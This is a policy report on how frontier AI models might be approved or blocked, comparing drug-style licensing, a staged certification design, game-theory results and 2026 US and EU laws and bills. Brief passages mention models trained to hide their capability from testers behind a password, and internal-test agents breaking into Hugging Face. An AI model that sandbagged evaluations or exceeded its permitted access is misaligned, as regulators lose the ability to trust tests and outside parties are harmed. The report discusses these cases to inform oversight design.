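| **Known firms** | A sponsor that submits the application | A few large developers, but many firms that adapt their models |
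| **Accepted experiments** | Trials that count known harms | Tests with no established measure of catastrophic risk |
| **Visible testing** | Trials registered with the FDA | Mostly internal tests, which developers document unevenly |
| **Control of market entry** | Doctors and insurers make unapproved drugs hard to sell | Large training runs are detectable, but copied files and foreign models are hard to control |
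| **Supporting institutions** | An established medical profession and a manageable number of firms | Few professional standards so far |

The FDA can combine the experience of thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule, but an AI model can change after approval. An agency would have to decide which changes need a new review. Reviewing every change would delay safety fixes, while reviewing none would soon leave the approval describing a model that nobody used. A failed drug does little harm on a shelf, but a thief could copy a model that had failed its tests, so Carpenter and Ezell ask whether approval should begin before training.

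They consider the lack of accepted experiments perhaps the most serious problem. Drug reviewers know that many medicines can damage the liver and how to measure the damage, but AI testers mostly look for dangers that somebody has already imagined. Financial regulators made this mistake before the 2008 crisis, when their stress tests didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. The problem now looks smaller for cyberattacks than for loss of control, since OpenAI identified Astra's hacking ability before release.

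An agency also needs enough staff to enforce its rules. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and AI has no comparable workforce. Even the FDA struggles to make companies finish the research they promised. Five years after it approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval may not exist yet but could develop. Drug regulation took most of a century to reach its present form. The 1906 law let the government inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but companies didn't need approval before selling them. An agency could similarly learn what to measure from lighter AI rules, such as registration and incident reporting. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that this gradual approach could fail if the first severe harm is irreversible.

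*Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024, an earlier draft) suggests that AI rules may be easier to reverse than drug rules, though Carpenter says this still needs research. Regulators, laboratories and doctors have built their work around drug approval, and similar dependence would take decades to develop in AI. If he is right, a new AI agency would be easier to undo, at least in its early years, than supporters of permissionless innovation fear.

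### Approval in stages

*Certified Safe* (2024) designs an imaginary Federal AI Administration, based mainly on the way the FAA certifies aircraft. Approval would work like this:

1. The developer reports how much computing power it plans to use. Only models above a threshold of 10²⁶ operations continue through the process.
2. Before training, the developer describes the model, its security measures and what it expects the model to be able to do at several points during training. It can't start without the agency's permission.
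3. During training, the developer checks those predictions. It also agrees with the agency on what it must show before release and which experiments would show it.
4. After training, the developer runs the experiments. The agency repeats a sample of them, possibly without revealing which, and decides whether to allow release.
5. After release, the agency inspects the developer and collects incident reports. It can suspend or withdraw its approval.

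The predictions give the agency a way to check whether the developer understands its own model. The developer has a reason to forecast honestly, because it risks a pause in training if it predicts too little ability and has to pay for safeguards it doesn't need if it predicts too much.

The plan labels its obstacles "shallow", "blurry" or "deep". It lists secret training as shallow, because few data centres can train such large models, and the agency's ability to hire enough experts as blurry. The deep problems include writing a complete list of safety requirements, showing that a model meets them, and stopping a company from secretly using an unapproved model internally.

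A company can deceive a regulator that relies on tests, as Volkswagen did when it fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions in the laboratory but not in normal driving. Regulators learned about the devices when an employee defied instructions and told them. An AI developer could try something similar by training a model to seem less capable unless the user enters a password. *Certified Safe* therefore recommends protecting whistleblowers and finding ways to verify that the model the agency tested is the one the company uses.

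The computing threshold is another serious problem, because smaller models can overtake larger ones within a few years. The best language model of 2021, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. By late 2023, a model with one fortieth as many outperformed it on a standard test of knowledge. The agency could lower its threshold to keep up, but it would then have to review many more models.

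### When a rule covers only one company in the chain

*Certified Safe* would regulate the model itself, not the products that other companies build with it. Narayanan and Kapoor would generally regulate the products instead. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) used game theory to study what happens when a safety rule covers only the model or only the products. Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East that the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* has since published the study.

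In the simplest version of their model, a developer builds a general-purpose model and adds an amount of safety *a*. An application company then adapts it, for example for writing clinical notes, and adds a further amount *b*. Customers pay more for a safer product. If the two companies split the revenue equally, their profits are

developer: ½(*a* + *b*) − *a*²

application company: ½(*a* + *b*) − *b*².

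The squared terms are the costs of adding safety. Without regulation, each company maximises its profit by adding 0.25. The table compares this with two possible rules.

| Rule | Developer adds | Application company adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Application company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| **Finished product must reach 0.4** | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
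| **Model must reach 0.5 and finished product 1.0** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The weak rule makes the product less safe than it would have been with no rule. The application company has to make up any shortfall in safety, so the developer can stop spending on safety and still share the revenue from a legal product. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule has this effect however the two companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share. The effect can happen only when the required safety level is below what the companies would have reached without regulation.

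The strong rule benefits both companies because each gains when the other spends more on safety. They could promise each other to spend more, but the application company acts last and would profit from breaking its promise. The law prevents this by making the promises binding.

These results assume that the regulator can measure safety and enforce its minimum perfectly, which is the hardest part of regulating frontier models. They also assume that customers pay for safety, and leave out harm to everyone else. That fits a hospital buying reliable software better than it fits the risk that a stranger uses a model to start an epidemic. If customers wouldn't pay to reduce that risk, companies might do little about it without a rule, so a weak rule would have less safety to undermine. The study is therefore a stronger warning about sector rules for ordinary reliability than about rules to prevent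 catastrophes.

### The informal approvals of 2026

The United States tried something close to approval in 2026 without creating an agency. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework for frontier models. The order said that nothing in the relevant section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, removing them from public access until 1 July.

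OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 openly on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead began with a preview for a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch. The government had used export controls against Anthropic, but OpenAI complied with a request.

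*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning research group Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing. It says the president took control of releases in near-total secrecy and without explicit authority from Congress. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but declined to publish it. The administration says the framework is voluntary, and the June order rules out licensing.

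Although the order didn't create a formal duty to ask permission, OpenAI had a strong reason to agree because it had just seen a competitor lose public access to two models. The Center for American Progress treats the export controls as an implicit threat to every developer. The timing supports this interpretation but doesn't prove it, since OpenAI described the preview as part of its continuing work with the government and may have had its own reasons for caution. The center also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

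As a test of approval power, the episode was encouraging only in its speed. The government held back GPT-5.6 for about twelve days, while a reactor licence takes years. But without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether officials examined the model carefully or gave in to OpenAI. The next developer, which bears the burden of proof, also can't know what evidence to prepare or how much would be enough.

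Control over releases also did not address the danger from OpenAI's internal testing. Agents in one of the company's internal tests broke into Hugging Face in the same month that the government cleared GPT-5.6.

### Capture and political pressure

An agency can supervise a handful of developers more easily than thousands, but a small industry also makes regulatory capture more likely. The agency would need the developers' knowledge and probably some of their former staff. This dependence can have very bad results when a company withholds information from officials, as Boeing did. Carpenter treats the risk of capture in AI as an open question.

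Large developers may support regulation without expecting to control the regulator. Andreessen suspects that such companies want to keep out smaller rivals. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, companies may instead want a law because it makes other firms keep their safety promises. Legislators could judge a company's motive by the rules it proposes. A company that mainly wants safety should accept tests that its own models might fail, while one that wants protection from competitors should prefer paperwork that it can easily afford.

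In 2026, political pressure was a more obvious danger than capture. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, and the administration was trying to designate the company a "supply chain risk". The dispute doesn't show that the export controls were retaliation, but secrecy makes that hard to rule out. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving one political party early access to a new model before an election, or blocking a model while a company his family has invested in releases its own. It also fears that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's answers about politics.

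Limits on hiring from industry would help protect an agency from capture but wouldn't stop the White House from giving it orders. Fixed terms for the agency's leaders and published reasons for each decision would make such orders harder to carry out unnoticed. Fixed terms would also make it harder for a new president to remove officials who had become too close to the industry.

### When delay moves the risk abroad

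If a country delays its own developers, foreign companies may release similar models anyway. The earlier formula represents this with *r*, the share of the risk that stopping one developer removes, which depends partly on how far behind the rivals are.

Suppose an American developer is nine months ahead of its closest foreign rival. A three-month review would leave it six months ahead. But if its lead is only two months and the review takes six, the foreign model will arrive four months before the American one. If the foreign developer is also less careful, the delay will have moved the risk abroad and perhaps increased it. An outright refusal would keep the capability out of circulation only until a rival caught up. That time is much more valuable if software companies use it to repair their security flaws.

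The Center for American Progress says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead over other developers, including Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, but it doesn't say how many months ahead they are. The comparison between Gopher and its much smaller successor suggests that a leading capability can become far cheaper within about two years. But that comparison is old and uses a test of general knowledge, so it is weak evidence about how quickly rivals could match a model like Mythos at hacking.

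Foreign competition is a stronger objection to controls on misuse than to rules about how companies train and test their models. If criminals need only one capable model, a foreign model that anybody can download may cancel most of the benefit of stopping an American one. But stopping a careless developer still removes one possible source of accidents in which a developer loses control of its own agents.

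*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that US export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading. That is a reason to doubt that such controls would give lasting protection, but not to abandon safety rules at home. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) criticises governments for removing safeguards in the hope that winning the AI race will make them secure. Abiri accepts that AI raises real national security problems but thinks they call for stronger regulation.

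Developers might also move to countries with weaker rules, as Carpenter and Ezell warn. Differences in drug rules didn't start a race to the bottom. Europe once had weaker standards than the United States but moved towards the American approach, and many observers now consider European rules stricter. This precedent is only partly reassuring, because a country that approves a bad drug mostly harms its own patients and so has a reason to tighten its rules, while a dangerous model could do much of its damage elsewhere.

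### Limits on the agency's power

A narrow law would reduce several of these problems. If it covered only the most capable models, the agency would need fewer reviewers. If it let the agency reject a model only for specified dangers, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, officials couldn't lawfully reject one because they disliked its political answers. They could still invent a security reason, so the agency would have to show its evidence to someone outside it.

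Deadlines would limit the harm from delay, especially if only a specific, published objection could extend them. But a hurried reviewer might object just to gain time, as Frances Kelsey did when she kept declaring the thalidomide application incomplete. She turned out to be right, but an official with a weaker case could do the same. The law would need to limit how often the agency could extend a deadline.

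The Center for American Progress would let a president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Courts can check whether officials followed the law only if it contains a standard and the officials give reasons. Judges may need to read some evidence in private, since a detailed account of a model's hacking methods could help attackers. A lawsuit can also last longer than a developer's lead over its rivals, so the law has to specify whether the model stays available during the case.

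International agreement is the most direct answer to foreign competition. Carpenter and Ezell think common minimum rules matter more for AI than for medicines because harm from a model could spread so easily. They also see a drawback, since countries with identical rules can't learn from one another's experiments. A shared minimum would still let governments try stricter approaches. Governments could check one another's compliance by monitoring large data centres, though this would become less reliable as dangerous models became cheaper to train.

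## Where current laws and bills place the burden

The American and European measures now in force mostly require disclosure. None requires a developer to get approval before releasing a frontier model, so the developer can release it unless officials act. Several proposals before Congress would change that. The table shows the situation in early December 2026.

| Measure and status | Who must show what | To whom | By what standard | If nobody acts |
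|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California SB 53** (in force) | Large developers disclose how they manage catastrophic risk | The public and state officials | The developer's own safety framework | The model goes ahead |
| **New York RAISE Act** (from January 2027) | Much the same as in California | The public and state officials | The developer's own safety framework | The model goes ahead |
| **Illinois SB 315** (audits from 2028) | Large developers show that they comply | Independent auditors | Compliance, not a maximum level of risk | The model goes ahead |
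| **US order of 2 June 2026** (in force) | Developers may offer early access | Federal agencies | None | The model goes ahead |
| **White House accord** (voluntary) | Signatories have their safety assessed | Internal and external auditors | None that a court can enforce | The model goes ahead |
| **EU AI Act** (in force) | Developers above a computing threshold manage systemic risks, or show that their model poses none | European Commission | "Sufficiently substantiated" arguments | The model goes ahead with extra duties |
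| **EU Product Liability Directive** (from 9 December 2026) | An injured person shows a defect, harm and a causal link | A court | In some complex cases, that a defect or causal link is likely | The developer pays nothing |
| **Anthropic's AEGIS** (draft) | The Commerce Department shows an imminent risk | A federal judge | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The model goes ahead |
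| **American AI Security Act** (bill) | Developers open the model to review | National Security Agency | Carrying out the agency's recommendations | The model waits up to 60 days, then goes ahead |
| **FRONTIER Act** (bill, July text) | The largest developers show adequate safeguards; the Commerce Secretary justifies any suspension | Licensed verifiers; a hearing, then the courts | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk; for a suspension, the risk is imminent | The model goes ahead |
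| **SAFE AI Act** (discussion draft) | Developers show that a model meets safety standards | Government evaluators | Standards the government has yet to write | A model that meets the standards goes ahead unless the Secretary blocks it |
| **MONITOR Act** (bill) | Developers show that a model deserves approval | A new federal regulator | The regulator's approval | The model waits |
| **Amodei's outline** (not a bill) | Developers assess risks before training and pass independent tests | Outside evaluators and the government | Mandatory safety thresholds | The outline leaves this open |
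| **Sanders and Casar's ban** (bill) | Developers meet new safety requirements; no evidence can justify superintelligence | A new federal department | Requirements the department has yet to write | Advanced development stops |

### Disclosure laws and voluntary promises

The main duties under California's SB 53 are to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's summary of the American rules. The bill version gave companies 15 days to report an incident and required them to share internal risk assessments with officials in confidence, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*.

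Under California's SB 53, a developer has to supply evidence but chooses the standard, because the law sets no maximum risk. A company whose framework tolerated a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe would have to publish that figure and follow the framework, but could then release the model. Supporters of the law can reply that few companies would dare to publish such a number, and that officials and rivals learn from what companies do publish.

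New York's law is similar to California's SB 53. Transformer's *We’re in the dumbest timeline* reported that Governor Kathy Hochul proposed in December 2025 to replace its text with SB 53's wording. Both states define a catastrophe as harm from a single incident. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* contrasts this with an early federal draft that had no such limit. A model that carried out a hundred unrelated cyberattacks, each causing $20 million of damage, would do $2 billion of damage without meeting the states' definition. Illinois goes further by requiring an independent audit every year from 2028. The audits should make companies' claims more reliable, but an auditor who checks compliance can't reject a model just because it is dangerous.

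Federal measures are weaker still. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to design a framework under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. The order rules out mandatory licensing, but officials still held back two companies' models that summer.

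In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump that relies on internal and external auditors. Nobody can sue a company for breaking it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which wants compulsory audits, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. If so, a company that promises an audit now may be unable to deliver a useful one later, and the accord has no provision for that.

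### Europe's two presumptions

A legal presumption treats something as true until somebody shows otherwise. A legislature can use a presumption to move the burden of proof on one question without moving it on others.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold, has high-impact capabilities and so poses a systemic risk, which subjects it to stricter rules. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It may argue that its model is an exception, but if the Commission finds the argument poorly supported, the stricter rules still apply.

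A model in that category can still go on sale without approval. Its developer must test it, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can later require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. The presumption therefore determines which developers must do safety work, but the Commission must still justify removing a model. A computing threshold can miss small models that turn out to be dangerous, but the Commission can designate those itself.

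The Product Liability Directive applies from 9 December 2026 and covers software, including AI. An injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered harm, and that the defect caused it. Few patients harmed by a large AI model could prove all this. The directive therefore requires courts to presume a defect if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect or causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it. The company can try to rebut the presumption.

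If a hospital's AI system recommends a dangerous dose and the developer has lost its testing records, the missing records can now hurt the developer's case, whereas under the old rules they would have hurt the patient's. This gives developers a reason to document their tests even where no regulator asks to see them.

The directive applies only after somebody has been hurt, so it shares the limits of liability that Shavell described. It also compensates only individuals, so Hugging Face couldn't have used it to recover the cost of the July break-in.

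### Proposals that make the government justify a halt

In October 2026 Anthropic circulated a draft bill, AEGIS, among members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's underlying plan covers developers that build very large models and either have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to test their models, publish safety plans and submit to regular review by outside evaluators. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

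To stop the model, the department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that clause after the export controls of June. But the clause would protect every developer from secret or political decisions, and a judge would have to give reasons.

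Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft AI safety bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, as quoted in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the July version of the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* describes a power for the Commerce Secretary to suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary could issue a provisional 45-day order after a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order.

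Anthropic's draft and the July FRONTIER text both put the burden of proof on the state and use the same figures for deaths and damage. But Anthropic's draft lets people use the model until the judge decides, while the FRONTIER text lets the Secretary stop the model first and defend the decision afterwards. This difference could matter more than the burden of proof if the developer plans to publish the model's files, because a judge can't recall them once they're published.

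The word "imminent" also sets a lower bar in FRONTIER than it seems to. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. On a literal reading, the Secretary would need to show that a material risk exists today, not that an attack is about to happen. A developer's lawyers would no doubt argue for the narrower meaning.

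FRONTIER sets a different test for routine oversight. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier to assess whether their safeguards are adequate. The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that ensure a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This is close to the earlier formula for when to hold a model back. If a model offers $20 billion of benefits and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion epidemic, the expected harm is $10 billion and the model passes. At 1 in 400, the expected harm is $25 billion and it fails. Both risks are at least a hundred times the 1 in 100,000 that Wasil and colleagues suggested for biological weapons.

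Weighing benefits makes the rule harder to attack as overregulation, because the verifier has to consider what people lose by waiting. But a safety auditor may not know what a model is worth to the economy, and the developer has an incentive to overstate it.

The bill gives verifiers a reason to be careful. If a model they approved turns out to have inadequate safeguards, the regulator must revoke their licence unless they can show that they identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to carry out. This puts the burden of proof on the verifiers, who judge the developer's evidence. A similar rule might have changed how Boeing's in-house reviewers behaved.

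The coverage rules are less convincing. Only a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years needs a verifier, so a company that had spent $30 billion on AI but earned little would be exempt. The regulator could raise the computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it, even though smaller models tend to match larger ones over time.

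Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte hasn't formally joined the new version. According to Hashim and colleagues, it still relies on independent verifiers and gives the government power to block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards.

### Proposals that make the model wait

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. The bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before releasing it, along with information about its training and safety tests. The agency would have 30 days to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could extend the review by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before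 release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations can help the government but can't replace it, because they lack the capacity and security clearances. The deadline addresses the usual complaint about drug and reactor approvals, which is that applicants can wait for years.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he announced on 3 December, has the opposite default, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as a full licensing system that would in effect formalise what the Trump administration has been doing. For people who worry about secret decisions, a public law with a named regulator would be an improvement even if it stopped more models.

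The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release. That would cover internal testing, where the Hugging Face attack began. Maloy says developers should be able to "show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

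SAFE would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. This resembles the speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo analysed. SAFE would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, so a victim like Hugging Face would have a claim.

Hashim considers SAFE the strongest of the three bills but criticises its timing. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, while most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If some measure of AI capability doubled every four months, it would grow about 23-fold in those 18 months.

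Dario Amodei's outline of 30 November goes well beyond the draft his company circulated six weeks earlier. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists its main elements, including risk assessments before training, safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing further, and government power to block unsafe models. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build a more advanced successor. Amodei still opposes a halt because he thinks authoritarian states would then build powerful AI first and people would lose great benefits.

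Representative Greg Casar said that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". His bill with Senator Bernie Sanders would suspend advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety requirements, and would permanently prohibit superintelligence. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that executives who broke the law could go to prison for decades, and that Sanders plans to revive the bill in January. The bill sets no burden of proof for superintelligence, because developing it would be illegal even with perfect evidence of safety. Even the *Statement on Superintelligence* left a way to end its prohibition. TechRadar also points out that regulators would have to decide when improvements across many abilities add up to superintelligence, and most of the legal fights would probably be over that decision.

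Two other proposals show that "mandatory testing" can mean different things. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, a 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to take part in Energy Department tests before release, which isn't the same as requiring them to pass. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), would require high-risk systems to demonstrate safety in government facilities and receive approval. It would also put union representatives on company boards and separate AI companies from cloud providers, neither of which has much to do with whether a model is safe.

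### One ambiguous model under three proposals

Suppose a developer above every threshold has trained a new model and wants to sell access to it. In a trial with harmless laboratory tasks, 14 of 100 novices succeed with the model's help and 8 of 100 succeed without it. The difference is six percentage points, with a margin of error of nearly nine. So the model might give no help, or it might almost triple a novice's chance of success. The developer's biologists disagree about whether to worry.

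Under Anthropic's draft, the developer publishes its trial results and releases the model. An outside evaluator reviews the trial and must decide whether it reveals an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Since the result is compatible with no effect, the evaluator probably finds that it doesn't. If the Commerce Department disagrees, it must take the same weak evidence to a judge, who would probably refuse to act. People keep using the model, and the department's best option is to run a larger trial of its own.

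Under the proposed American AI Security Act, a developer would give its model to the NSA, which would have 60 days to act. If the agency's biologists wanted a larger trial, they couldn't recruit and train several hundred novices in that time. Realistically, they could either let the deadline pass, in which case the developer would release the model, or recommend stronger filters on biology questions as a precaution. MeriTalk's account of the bill includes no requirement that the NSA prove danger before making a recommendation. The agency could therefore impose safeguards on thin evidence, and whether it did would depend on how attentive it was.

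Under the MONITOR Act, the model stays off the market until the regulator approves it. Suppose the regulator wants the developer to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the model raises novices' success rate by no more than five percentage points. Even if the model gives no help, the developer would need a trial with about 360 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of showing this. The trial might take most of a year. It might be quicker for the developer to add strong filters and argue that they make the question irrelevant.

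If the model is harmless, Anthropic's draft gives the best result and MONITOR makes users wait many months. If it is dangerous, only MONITOR reliably keeps it from a terrorist during the trial. The NSA review works well in both cases if filters are cheap and effective, because the public gets most of the model's benefits without its riskiest answers. It works badly if determined users can get around the filters, because the agency has no time to discover that they can.

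Some of these results could reverse, depending on the standard of proof. If MONITOR's regulator accepted the original trial as sufficient proof, the model would reach the market sooner than under an NSA review that took the full 60 days.

### Whether federal law should override the states

Preemption, a federal law's power to override state laws on the same matter, can lower the burden on developers even when the federal law looks strict. If Congress required only disclosure and barred the states from requiring more, California couldn't later demand proof of safety.

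This was the main objection to the Great American AI Act, the June draft that became FRONTIER. ArcaMax quoted Carson, of the advocacy group ARI, as saying it turned the current floor on state AI laws into "a federal ceiling". The July version narrowed the clause. It barred states from imposing new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting, but still let them regulate how people use AI and protect minors. Purser welcomed the change in a statement published by Capitol Releases. On its face, the July clause would also have let a state order a dangerous model shut down, because shutdowns aren't on the list of barred duties, although a developer would surely contest that in court.

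As of December, the revised FRONTIER Act, SAFE and MONITOR would all leave stronger state laws in place, and Jacobs calls SAFE "a floor – not a ceiling". Anthropic's draft would still override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. In June the company had written that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", so whether its draft fits that position depends on whether the draft counts as strong. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a September draft in the Senate combined preemption with a power to block unsafe models.

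Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that technology groups argue differing state rules create an excessive compliance burden. This is a reasonable complaint about paperwork, and the evidence on fixed costs supports it. There is also a democratic argument for preemption. A developer can't easily build a different frontier model for each state, so the strictest large state may end up setting the rule for people who never voted for its legislature. But the same argument also counts against preemption, because a lax national rule would expose Californians to risks their own legislature wanted to prevent.

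On 18 November, California Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations for independent testing at every stage of a model's training and use. The recommendations, which are not yet law, would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to develop more capable AI, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, argues that the state can act faster than Congress and that developers couldn't relocate their researchers in a few months to avoid its rules. He thinks federal preemption is now unlikely and considers a court challenge the bigger threat. He sees the matter as urgent because he believes AI could soon do nearly all the work of designing its successors. Someone who doubts that has less reason to prefer a quick state law to a better national one.

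From January the Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 and 67 votes if everyone votes, so a bill that Trump opposed would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee has endorsed a "kill switch" for models that go rogue, as *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported in October. However, a kill switch stops a model after something has gone wrong, and it is much easier to support than a rule that delays the release of every new model.
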